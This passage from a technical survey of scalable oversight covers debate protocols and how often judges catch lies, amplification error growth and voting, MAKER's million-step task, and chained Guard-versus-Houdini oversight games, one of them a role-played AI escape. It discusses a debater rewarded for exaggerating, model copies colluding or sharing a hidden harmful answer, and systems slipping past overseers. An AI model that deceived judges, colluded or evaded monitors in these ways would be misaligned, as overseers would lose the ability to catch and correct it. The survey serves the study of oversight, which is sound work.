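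The sensitivity limit prevents the factoring trick. If Alice claims that none of ten ranges contains a factor, her conclusion depends on all ten sub-claims and has a ρ of 10. With a limit of 4, she loses in the first round, even though Bob doesn't know where the factor is. An honest Alice loses in the same way if her true claim depends on ten separate facts. Denying such a claim is much easier, because she only has to name one sub-claim that is false. Then ρ is 1, and Bob examines the sub-claim she names.

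### How often Bob catches a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. Her answers to the sub-claims lead to that answer, and correcting the wrong ones would reverse it, so the wrong ones form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

Alice then has to defend a wrong answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, the probability that she has lost or is defending an answer the judge will reject is at least

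$$\rho^{-d}$$

An honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. After $\rho^d$ debates, Bob has about a 63% chance of having caught a lie, and 4.6 times as many debates raise this to 99%. The table compares these debate counts with the size of the full tree for ρ = 4 and 99 sub-claims per split.

| Levels | $\rho^d$ | Debates for a 99% chance of a catch | Leaves in the full tree |
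|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,714 | $9.5\times10^9$ |
| 10 | $1.0\times10^6$ | $4.8\times10^6$ | $9.0\times10^{19}$ |
| 20 | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | $5.1\times10^{12}$ | $8.2\times10^{39}$ |

Every debate ends with a human judgment. If each judgment takes a minute, settling one question takes about two working weeks at five levels, 40 working years at ten, and 42 million working years at twenty. The saving over the full tree is enormous in every row, but an organisation would only do the work in the first.

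The earlier example, with ten levels, three sub-claims per split and ρ = 1.5, shows the improvement over prover-estimator debate. The bound on Bob's circuit there was about $2.9\times10^{15}$ gates. With sampling, 264 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability. Alice answers 30 sub-claims in each debate, or 7,920 in total, compared with 59,049 leaves in the full tree. The new protocol saves work whenever ρ is well below *q*, whereas the old bound required $\rho^2$ to be below *q*.

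Cross-examination can still be the better choice when human time is scarcer than computation. Li and colleagues note that it would settle the full tree with one human query, but the debaters would have to work through every leaf. With five levels and a thousand model runs per second, this would take each debater about 110 days. At the same speed, the sampling protocol takes Alice less than an hour but requires 4,714 human answers.

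### A lower bound for every black-box protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no cleverer protocol can do much better. Suppose that every split in Alice's tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that a checker reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever people's answers to the leaf questions turn out to be. The number of queries *m* must then satisfy

$$m\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

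The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, Alice's claim is true. No matter how the checker chooses its questions, there is some set of leaves that it asks about with probability at most $m/\rho^d$ and whose answers, if reversed, would make the claim false. In the second world, people answer exactly those leaf questions differently. The checker sees the same evidence in both worlds unless it asks one of those questions. To be right in both worlds, it has to reach different verdicts at least 1 − 2ε of the time, which gives the inequality.

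At ρ = 4 and ten levels, a checker with a 1% error rate needs at least 1.03 million queries. The protocol uses 4.8 million, so better proofs or better rules could reduce that number by at most a factor of five. In cross-examination with a varying judge, by contrast, tighter analysis alone seemed able to remove more than 99% of the published overhead.

The theorem assumes that the tree is fixed, that the checker can see all of it, and that no two leaves contain the same question. If 66 papers all rely on one survey, a single question about the survey might be enough, and the bound does not apply. A different argument for the same claim may have a lower ρ or fewer levels.

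The bound counts queries by Bob and the judge together, so it does not set a minimum for human answers alone. In the theory, Bob's queries stand for his predictions of what people would say. He could rehearse 4.8 million debates against a copy of Alice, predict the judge's answer in each, and bring a person only the debates he expects to win. This variant, which Li and colleagues do not describe, would replace most of the human work with computation, but Bob's predictions would have to be very accurate. If he is wrong about 0.1% of the final answers, people would have to sort through up to 4,800 false alarms to find a handful of real errors.

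Faster hardware would speed up each prediction, and better software might help Bob predict more accurately, but neither changes the number of leaves someone has to check. The same limit applies to Alice if she can learn what people think only by asking, because she then needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ queries to find the answer herself. By this measure the overhead of checking her is small, since answering the question already takes many queries.

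### Arguments that are cheaper to check

The next table shows how the margin of a vote affects the amount of work the protocol requires, assuming that all ten levels are votes on 99 sub-claims with the same margin.

| Sub-claims in favour, out of 99 | ρ | $\rho^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.98 | 926 |
| 80 | 2.58 | 13,100 |
| 66 | 3.88 | 780,000 |
| 55 | 9.17 | $4.2\times10^9$ |
| 50 | 50 | $9.8\times10^{16}$ |

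Flatter arguments can also help. Three levels of unanimous 99-way votes have almost a million leaves but a $\rho^d$ below 8. But a calculation of a million steps that must all be right has a $\rho^d$ of a million, whether Alice divides it into twenty levels of two or six levels of ten. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the earlier protocol, Barnes wrote that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is "the rate at which you get evidence for which debater is dishonest". In the new protocol this rate is at least $\rho^{-d}$ per debate.

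Adding reviewers at the bottom of an argument does not make it more robust in this sense. Under cross-examination, having nine people vote on each clause of the 1,000-clause contract helped because Bob could point to the bad clause. When Bob samples instead, he has to pick that clause and then one of the wrong votes on it. If only five of the nine votes are wrong, the sensitivity rises from 1,000 to 1,800. To lower it, Alice needs several lines of evidence for the conclusion itself, so that no single clause or step can overturn the conclusion.

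Mathematical proofs rarely allow this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate only the claims that depend on uncertain evidence. A proof checker reads the whole proof without human judgment, so the bound does not apply to that part of the argument.

### A different model of the judge

The bound also depends on treating human judgment as a black box that could give any pattern of answers. Classical interactive proofs look inside the computation they check, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgment, since it would require something like reading its code. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough to avoid the bound.

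Chen and colleagues' low-degree oracle is one such assumption, and it needs a single query. Their other assumption, that a small fraction of wrong answers can't change the output, doesn't avoid the bound. Li and colleagues show that, for a single split, this assumption amounts to bounding ρ with equal weights on all the answers. Equal weights can require more queries than necessary. In a ten-level tree with 66 of 99 sub-claims in favour at each split, errors in about one leaf in 45 million can reverse the conclusion, so even spot checks need on the order of 45 million queries. Bob's weighted sampling needs on the order of 780,000, because he ignores the sub-claims that Alice already concedes.

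### Training with a rare penalty

Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, the new one covers each question separately, and Bob's strategy works against any strategy Alice uses. The earlier protocol relied on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob adapts to a strategy Alice has already chosen. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both sides, but this is only loosely true for Bob. His sampling wins almost every time with enough repetitions, but he would win sooner if he happened to know which sub-claim was false.

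Because Bob's strategy is a fixed calculation, a developer could write it as an ordinary program and train only Alice. Bob's estimates never became reliable in Guan and Hou's experiment, and this change would fix that problem, but not Alice's incoherent sub-claims. A developer could also use a trained Bob in half of the debates and the program in the other half. This would keep at least half of the guaranteed catch rate, and the actual rate could be higher than the guarantee.

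Li and colleagues do not analyse how many debates training would take, so any estimate has to be inferred from the catch rate. Settling a single question takes about $\rho^d$ debates. Training might need far fewer per question if being caught on one question makes Alice more honest on others. But the guarantee would then no longer cover each question separately, because it would depend on how well her honesty generalises.

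Training may also be slow. At ρ = 4 and ten levels, if Alice lies in half of her debates, Bob might catch her only once in two million debates. If she lies in 1% of them, he might catch her once in 105 million. Lies therefore become harder to train away as they become rarer. A larger penalty increases the effect of each catch but does not make catches more frequent. With five levels and ρ = 2, Bob catches at least one in 32 lies, which gives a much more usable training signal.

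These estimates assume a judge who never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If 1% of the verdicts are random errors, an honest Alice with a ten-level argument loses about 10,000 debates in every million, and a dishonest Alice may lose only one more. Distinguishing them by win rate with 99% confidence would take roughly 245 billion debates, because the number required now grows with $\rho^{2d}$.

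Training on single debates could also teach Alice to exaggerate. Suppose 50 of 99 papers support her claim and the limit on ρ is 4. If she reports the count accurately, she fails the sensitivity test and loses every time. If she says that 66 papers support it, she passes, and Bob has about a 24% chance of picking one of the 16 papers she misreported. She can then defend that false sub-claim with more exaggerated votes, and over ten levels Bob may catch her in as few as one debate in a million. Millions of repetitions would probably expose her, but a training run with one debate per question would reward the exaggeration almost every time.

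## Amplification by breaking tasks into parts: depth, errors and the cost of repetition

In a debate, an opponent picks the branch that a person looks at, and nobody has to examine the rest. Amplification has no opponent to make that choice, so someone has to work through every branch of the decomposition tree, and an error in any of them can reach the final answer.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) to mean a person working with a model *M*. Training consists of repeatedly making *M* imitate Amp(*M*). *M* starts by answering at random, so it first learns to answer the questions that the person can answer without help, and only then helps the person with harder ones.

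If every imitation were perfect and the rounds never stopped, *M* would answer like a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Alignment researchers call this limit HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". They hope this tree of people would be far more capable than one person while still reflecting human judgment, but nobody has proved either.

Running the tree directly is infeasible. If each person asks ten sub-questions and the tree is six levels deep, it has a million leaf calls and needs 1,111,111 people in total. At an hour each, one answer takes about 556 working years.

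### Training instead of running the tree

Training replaces the tree with a series of rounds. The first round teaches *M* to answer the simplest questions and each later round adds a level, so seven rounds cover six levels of splitting. Within a round, each training question takes one person and ten calls to *M*. The finished model answers the top question in a single call.

In exchange, every round adds an imitation error. Suppose *M* miscopies 0.1% of the answers it learns, at random, and a combined answer is right only if all ten sub-answers are. *M*'s error rate is then 0.1% after one round, 1.1% after two, 10.5% after three and 67% after four. A full tree would have the same error rates if each member erred 0.1% of the time. Training removes the need for a million calls, but there are still a million opportunities for error, so to get the top question right 90% of the time, *M* could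 miscopy only about one answer in ten million.

Error rates are much lower for questions with robust answers. The stability ρ from prover-estimator debate limits how far errors in sub-answers carry over to the main answer, so the error rate after each round is at most ρ times the previous rate, plus the new imitation error. If ten sub-answers are all true and a majority decides, ρ is 2. With an imitation error of 0.1% per round, the error rate after seven rounds is then at most 12.7%, whether or not the errors are independent. A low ρ therefore helps amplification for much the same reason that it helps debate.

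Christiano and colleagues observed this loss of accuracy in 2018, when they tested amplification on five small algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written algorithm instead of a person to split each task into parts. In one task, the model is given a rule that rearranges 64 items and must find where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications. To find the item's position after 40 applications, the algorithm first gets its position after 20, then repeats the question from that position. The other tasks involved chains of assignments, sums over selected values of a function, shortest paths and connected groups in a network.

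On the rearrangement task, the trained model was always less accurate than the combination of splitter and model that it imitated. That combination was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down, because it needed several right answers from the model at once. These losses were small enough that amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question.

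Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification consulted the splitting algorithm only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. At a minute each, a person could handle 24,000 consultations in ten working weeks.

Errors may have grown less than the arithmetic above suggests because a model can learn a general rule instead of copying answers. If the answers it learns from contain scattered mistakes, the rule can be more accurate than those answers. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model may solve a task quite differently from the way the splitter divided it. They also warn that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems, and expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

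### Repetition and voting

The usual remedy for random errors is to do the work several times. A task of 1,000 dependent steps, each with a 1% chance of error, succeeds with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. If seven independent workers do each step and the majority decides, a step fails only when at least four are wrong, which happens about once in three million steps. The task then succeeds about 99.97% of the time.

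The number of votes needed per step grows slowly with the length of the task. Eleven votes per step make a million steps about as reliable as seven votes make a thousand. The total work, however, depends on where the voting takes place. In the ten-way tree, having seven people vote on each answer before anyone uses it multiplies the work by seven. If each voter instead gathers a separate set of sub-answers, each with seven voters of its own, the number of leaf calls rises from $10^6$ to $70^6$, or about 118 billion.

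These figures hold only if errors are independent. Suppose that on 0.1% of steps every voter makes the same mistake. The task can then succeed at most $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, of the time, and adding voters doesn't raise that limit.

John von Neumann studied how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts in 1952, when the parts were vacuum tubes. In his analysis the component that counts the votes can fail too. If it takes the majority of three inputs that are each wrong with probability η, and fails with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

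$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)$$

When ε is below 1/6, repeated voting can hold the error rate steady. Above 1/6, adding layers of voting doesn't stop the output from drifting towards a coin toss. Even below the threshold, the method can require a lot of redundancy. Von Neumann estimated that a machine with 2,500 tubes, each failing once in 200 operations, would need about 14,000 parallel lines in place of each wire to run for eight hours between errors.

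Amplification with voting has a threshold of the same kind. Suppose each round produces three combined answers to every question, each from ten fresh sub-answers, and *M* learns the majority answer. If *M*'s current error rate is *e*, a combined answer is wrong with probability at most $10e$, and at least two of the three are wrong with probability at most $3(10e)^2$. Adding an imitation error of ε, the new error rate is at most

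$$\varepsilon + 300e^2$$

If ε is at most 1/1,200, the error rate stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow. At ε = 0.05%, the error rate never exceeds 0.061%. Tripling the work therefore lets *M* miscopy up to one answer in 1,200, instead of one in ten million.

The weak point is the assumption that the three answers fail independently. If *M* has learned a wrong answer to a question, it will usually give the same answer when asked again, and the original requirement then applies even with voting. People share mistakes too, so using human voters does not remove the problem.

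Christiano treats random and systematic failures as separate research problems. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of copies of him would outvote the one that had this urge. He calls building such a group reliability amplification. But a clever argument that could persuade one copy to sabotage the work would also persuade ten. He calls protection against such attacks security amplification. He proposed dividing the input so finely that no copy sees a whole harmful argument, but later concluded that this could not work on its own.

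### Trials with people

The research organisation Ought (2018) built two web tools to test how well people can solve problems in pieces. Mosaic organised the work as a tree of questions, and Relay let participants try other ways of dividing it. Ought later turned from producing answers to checking them, and published a trial in which people judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time (Ought, 2020).

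In each case, an expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. The expert then built a small tree of sub-claims and supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

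The analysis covers 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With a two-level tree, the method rejected 24 of 25 false claims but also 14 of 24 true ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. A one-level tree reached 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real.

Even the 69% is optimistic, because Ought chose the rule for combining judges' estimates after seeing the results. The rule used the lowest estimates for each step and a pass mark of 23%. With the median estimate and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy was 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, so a small change in the rule could reverse many verdicts.

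The two-level trees took about 32 judgments per claim, and the one-level trees took seven. A review might be only 5,000 characters long, so one person could have read all of it instead. Ought used short texts so that experts could supply the right answers, and hoped eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books. With longer arguments, the all-steps rule would have rejected many more true claims. Passing 10 of 24 true claims with an average of 4.2 steps corresponds to a pass rate of about 81% per step. At that rate, a true claim with 50 steps would pass 0.003% of the time.

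Many mistakes happened because the evidence did not fit into a short quotation. One false claim described the people in a film as high-school activists, and the supporting quotations used the words "kids" and "brats". The review made clear in several places that they were older, but the rebuttal could use only quotations of about 200 characters. Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing, which no quotation could show.

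Ought planned larger trees and better instructions, which might have fixed some of these problems. A reader later commented on Owain Evans's announcement of the trial, asking what had happened to the project and what that implied for similar schemes. The trial is too small to support conclusions about them.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked far better on a task with very regular steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves, and one wrong move makes it incorrect.

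MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. For each move, the system collects answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other.

If an answer is right with probability *p* and all wrong answers agree with each other, the right one wins with probability

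$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With one error per thousand answers, a lead of two votes would leave about a 65% chance of a mistake somewhere in the million moves. A lead of three reduces this to about 0.1%. MAKER used a lead of three and made no mistakes.

For a fixed *p*, the necessary lead *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*. Each step takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average, so the total number of calls grows as $s \ln s$. The next table shows how many votes per step give a 95% chance of completing the whole task without an error, based on the formulas by Meyerson and colleagues.

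| Accuracy of one answer | Votes per step, million-step task | Votes per step, billion-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 4 |
| 99% | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 14 |
| 60% | 210 | 295 |
| 51% | 21,000 | 29,650 |

Making the task a thousand times longer increases the number of votes per step by at most about half. Accuracy has a much larger effect, but it is held constant in the growth rate $s \ln s$. The cost also rises steeply if each call covers several moves, because two answers then match only if they agree on every move. With 99% accuracy per move, calls that cover 1,000 moves cost about 17,000 times as much as single-move calls, according to the formula.

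Several features of the puzzle helped. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each position fits in a few lines and contains everything needed for the next move. Every step has one right answer, so software can count matching votes without judging whether two answers mean the same thing. The model's error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased, and Meyerson and colleagues could measure it beforehand because they knew the correct moves. They used the puzzle to test long chains of steps, and acknowledge that a short program solves it almost instantly.

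Even here, errors were not fully independent. In a preliminary test that ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But over the full million steps, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, both signs that the model had become confused, made these shared errors less common.

One step took 18 votes because the model kept reading a stack from the wrong end and so moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two of the wrong answers had this same move but placed the disk at opposite ends of the stack, so they counted as different candidates and split the vote. If the model had made this mistake more consistently, the wrong move could have won.

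Meyerson and colleagues suggest that tiny steps could also make AI systems safer, because each call has a narrow purpose that people can audit and separate calls have less opportunity to collude. Their experiment did not test this, since it included no attempt at deception. If a model had a hidden tendency to give a particular harmful answer, its copies could all vote for that answer without communicating.

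### Less regular tasks

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step beyond fixed instructions by letting the model decide how to split multiplication problems. The model proposes how to divide a problem into two simpler ones, votes on the proposals in separate calls, and repeats the process to a depth of five. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Voting improved accuracy on both, but the overhead was large for arithmetic. One multiplication takes about 750 calls if the winning answer needs three votes and every branch runs to full depth.

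Later work on voting has mostly kept the assumption of independent errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a voting scheme for business tasks, justifies the assumption by varying the random seed and sampling temperature between calls. These settings vary the wording and reasoning of an answer, but they don't change what the model has learned. The step that took MAKER 18 votes shows how one misreading can recur across samples from the same model.

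*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) applies decomposition to value-added tax. The system has to classify a transaction, find the jurisdiction and rate, and check for exemptions and cases where the buyer pays the tax. The paper warns that errors in such pipelines are rarely independent, because a wrong classification can cause errors in every later step.

Dependence between steps can make complete success more likely. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right 77% of the time. If errors always fall on the same transactions, all five are right 95% of the time. Dependence between voters on the same step makes complete success less likely, because voting can't correct the errors they share. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of dependence a pipeline has, and an overall error rate doesn't show this.

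A multi-step agent can also do worse than a shorter method. *Less Is More*, a 2026 study of questions about program code, compared an agent that used tools over several steps with a simpler approach. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the agent matched the right result 25.0% of the time and the simpler method 58.3%. The agent solved no task that the simpler method couldn't. It often retrieved a large, partly relevant set of results and then reasoned wrongly about it.

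The study suggests that accumulating errors explain the result but did not isolate their effect. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, so at 90% accuracy per step it would have succeeded about 60% of the time. If independent errors were the only cause, a 25% success rate would imply about 75% accuracy per step. Poor tool choices or information lost between steps could also explain the difference.

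*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more general theory of when checking keeps errors from growing with depth. It borrows methods used to analyze low-density parity-check codes, a type of error-correcting code that took three decades to become practical. In its basic model, an agent either certifies a correct answer or gives none, so failures are visible. MAKER fits the overall pattern, but its votes can be wrong, which the basic model does not allow. The theory does not cover debate between language models, where messages can be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong". Extending it to such messages would require a different kind of analysis.

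Voting has a further problem when the work is open-ended. Suppose a question has 99 acceptable answers and one harmful one, and each worker picks among them at random. If votes for different acceptable answers are counted separately, the harmful answer is as likely to win as any other, and more votes won't reduce its 1% chance. A model could group equivalent answers before the count, but its judgments about equivalence would be another source of error.

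### Tasks that don't split cheaply

The main objection to amplification is that many tasks can't be broken into parts efficiently. Christiano and colleagues concede that dividing an interesting problem can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. For example, a film review of 5,000 characters contains 25 passages of 200 characters. If a judgment depends on how two passages relate, and nobody knows which two, checking every pair takes 300 comparisons. A book of 600,000 characters has about 4.5 million pairs of such passages. Summaries can reduce that number, but whoever writes them has to know which details will matter later.

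Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting the task doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one, the model can learn from the group's answers, and the next round can start from the improved model. If every round multiplied some measure of ability by 1.1, a tenfold improvement would take 25 rounds. The corresponding tree has $10^{25}$ leaves, but training never visits them.

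This reply answers the objection about computation better than the one about errors. If every sub-answer matters, 25 rounds without voting would require an impossibly accurate model. With three-way voting, a model that miscopies at most one answer in 1,200 is accurate enough for any number of rounds, but only if the voters' errors are independent. The reply also assumes that each round adds ability. If progress stops at some level because nobody can find a useful way to split the task, further rounds only add errors.

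Human organisations often outperform individuals, which Christiano and colleagues take as support for their approach. They add that copies of a model don't have conflicting interests and can work one after another on problems that people couldn't do in parallel. But members of an organisation usually spend months or years learning their part of a problem. A scientist may need to hold an entire hypothesis in mind to notice what is wrong with it, and amplification has to get the same result from contributors who each see a small piece. Christiano wrote in *Capability amplification* (2019) that making a group of weak agents more capable looked less tractable than the other problems he had outlined.

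Finding a good way to split a task can be hard. *Solving math problems by relay* describes a small experiment in which people continued one another's unfinished work. One problem about primes had an obvious self-contained part, a fast primality test that someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. When no such part is obvious, somebody has to understand the problem well enough to find one. Amplification can also delegate the choice of split, as the multiplication system did, but voting on a split helps only if the voters can recognise a good one.

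Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly decompose. They point out that any computation by a language model already breaks down into simple processor operations, and they hope that a useful split into tasks in ordinary language exists at some higher level. For oversight, the pieces must also be large enough for human judgment to apply. For example, a person can check whether one logic gate in a program gives the right output, but that check doesn't show whether the program steals passwords.

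## Overseeing ever stronger systems in a chain: how many steps help

Nested scalable oversight divides the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees into smaller steps, rather than dividing the task as amplification does. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, developers treat the stronger system as trusted and let it oversee the next, and so on up to the system they want to control.

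In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) observe that most guarantees for such chains had been qualitative. Other dangerous technologies have to meet numerical limits, such as the US requirement that a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. Engels and colleagues therefore built a model to estimate how often a chain would fail.

### Scoring one step

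The model treats each step as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually stronger system that tries to get past it, called the Houdini. Scores follow the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two scores matters. If the Guard's score is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, 76% when it leads by 200 points, and 91% when it leads by 400.

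Each language model receives two scores per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, because a model that detects tricks well may not play them well. Engels and colleagues fitted these scores to the win rates between all pairs of models, then compared the scores with each model's general capability. They measured general capability by Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

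Engels and colleagues expected the relationship between a model's general capability and its score in a game to have three parts. Below some level of capability, the model can't play the game at all, so its score is flat. The score then rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as possible, where it levels off. They checked this on a simple counting game, in which players add between one and four to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and all three parts appeared. The chain calculation for the oversight games uses only the sloping part.

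### Smaller steps, more chances to fail

Suppose that the target system is *D* points above the first Guard in general capability, and that *n* equal steps cover this gap. Let *A* be the Guard's lead in game score over a Houdini of the same general capability. If one point of general capability adds one point to both game scores, the Houdini's lead at every step is $D/n - A$. All the steps have to succeed, so the chain works with probability

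$$P(n)=\left(1+10^{(D/n-A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

More steps make $D/n$ smaller, which helps the Guard in each game, but each step also adds a chance to fail, which the exponent $-n$ accounts for. The table shows the results for a gap of 1,000 points and a Guard's advantage of 800. With that advantage, the Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 99% of the time.

| Steps | Gap per step | Success of one step | Success of the whole chain |
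|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 84.9% | 72.1% |
| 4 | 250 | 96.0% | 84.8% |
| 6 | 167 | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 100 | 98.3% | 83.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.0% | 34.9% |

Six steps are best here, though four do almost as well. The Guard's success rate in each game can't rise above 99%, so going beyond six steps mostly adds risk.

Engels and colleagues couldn't solve for the best number of steps in general, but they found it for extreme cases. When the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number for a gap of $D$ points approaches $D\ln(10)/400$, or one step for every 174 points. When the Guard has no advantage over an equally capable Houdini, a single step is always best, but at a gap of 1,000 points it succeeds only 0.3% of the time.

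There is also a crossover point between overseeing the target directly and adding one intermediate system. Comparing $P(1)$ with $P(2)$ shows that two steps are better only if

$$10^{D/800}>\frac{2}{1-10^{-A/400}}$$

With an advantage of 200 points, adding a step does more good than harm only if the gap is more than about 373 points. However large the advantage, the gap has to be more than 241 points.

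The chain needs few extra systems, since six steps require only five intermediate models. High reliability, however, requires the Guard to have a much larger advantage. For a 1,000-point gap, a 99% success rate requires *A* to be about 1,280, which means the Guard could lose to an equally capable Houdini only about once in 1,600 games. Direct oversight would allow only one loss in 31,000 games. To reduce the chain's failure rate to 1 in 100,000, the Guard could lose only once in about 1.6 million games, and confirming that rate would require playing millions of games.

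### When ever more steps help

For a fixed total gap, the best number of steps in this model is always finite, because a Guard sometimes loses even to a Houdini no more capable than itself. Adding steps without limit would help only if each step's chance of failure shrank faster than its gap. Suppose one large step fails 20% of the time and the failure rate is proportional to the square of the gap. Ten steps would then each fail 0.2% of the time, for a total of about 2%, and a hundred steps would bring the total down to about 0.2%. If the failure rate were only proportional to the gap, the total would stay between 18% and 20% however many steps there were.

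Longer chains can also reach further if Guards improve faster than Houdinis. Suppose each point of general capability adds one point to a Guard's score but only half a point to a Houdini's. If the Guard starts with a 400-point advantage and each step climbs 200 points of general capability, each step is more likely to succeed than the last. The chance that every step succeeds never falls below 68%, however long the chain.

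If Houdinis improve faster than Guards, adding steps eventually stops helping, but a chain may still be far better than direct oversight. In one example from Engels and colleagues, Houdini scores rise twice as fast as Guard scores, and the target is 2,000 points ahead on both general capability and game score. Direct oversight would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. The best chain has 11 steps and succeeds about 8% of the time, and most of the risk is in the last few steps.

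### Results for debate and three other games

In the debate game, language models played the judge (the Guard) and the two debaters (the Houdinis). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges scored higher, while the debaters' scores stayed flat. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, the judges' scores were mostly flat too.

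Engels and colleagues put the fitted lines into their chain formula. At a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. In one of these, villagers try to identify a hidden killer; in another, a model inspects code for hidden faults; and in the third, a model tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis. The estimates fall further for wider gaps.

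*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate's result as the highest of the four, but the result is less impressive than that comparison suggests. A judge who ignored the transcript and tossed a coin would be right half the time against debaters of any strength, so the fitted chain is only 1.7 percentage points better than having that judge oversee the strongest system directly.

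The flat debater scores also mean that a chain adds little. If strong debaters are no harder to judge than weak ones, the first Guard's chance of success is the same whichever system it faces, and later steps can only lower the overall chance, so one step is best. The fitted line for debaters must rise slightly, though, because the blog post accompanying *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* reports that the best number of steps grows with the gap in every game except the coding one. The post also reports success rates close to zero in these games beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. That is hard to reconcile with nearly flat debater scores, which would keep the success rate for debate close to its starting value.

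### What the fits rest on

The experiments used up to 15 language models, all released by early 2025. Their Arena scores ran from 1,103 for a small Llama model to 1,377 for a version of ChatGPT-4o, a range of 274 points. No two models were 400 points apart, so even the headline figures are extrapolations. In the model with equal slopes, a second step can't help when the gap is below 241 points, and the tested range is only 33 points wider than that.

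Engels and colleagues didn't run a chain either, but measured single games and multiplied the fitted probabilities. The Guard won these games by picking the right answer or catching the Houdini. In a real chain, the overseen system must also become trustworthy enough to act as the next Guard, and catching it in a lie doesn't make it honest. The Guards in these games also followed prompts to do their best, which a system that had slipped past an earlier overseer might not do.

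The coding game shows that a score can measure something other than oversight. Houdini scores rose steeply with general capability because stronger models' faulty code more often worked, meaning it passed the ordinary tests and failed on the chosen input. When Engels and colleagues considered only the hidden faults that worked, those from stronger models were no harder to detect. Once nearly all of a model's attempts work, its score can no longer improve in this way, so extending the straight line would exaggerate the danger. The faults were also simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, so the present scores may exaggerate how well Guards would do.

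In the escape game, a third model narrated events and decided at the end whether the AI system had escaped. The same character, a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the transcripts as someone for the AI system to manipulate. Each pair of models played 50 games, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Engels and colleagues caution that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, that Arena scores are an imperfect measure of capability, and that real debaters might collude to deceive the judge.

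The model also counts one game per step, while a deployed system would have many opportunities to get past the Guard. An Elo score can't show whether this repetition helps or hurts the Guard. It hurts if the Guard has to win every game, because small failure rates add up, but it helps if a single catch is enough for the developer to shut the system down.

### Whether steps fail independently

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps fail independently. Some evidence from ordinary coding work supports this assumption. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 programming requests. For each model, a constant failure rate per request predicted the share of error-free chains to within three percentage points.

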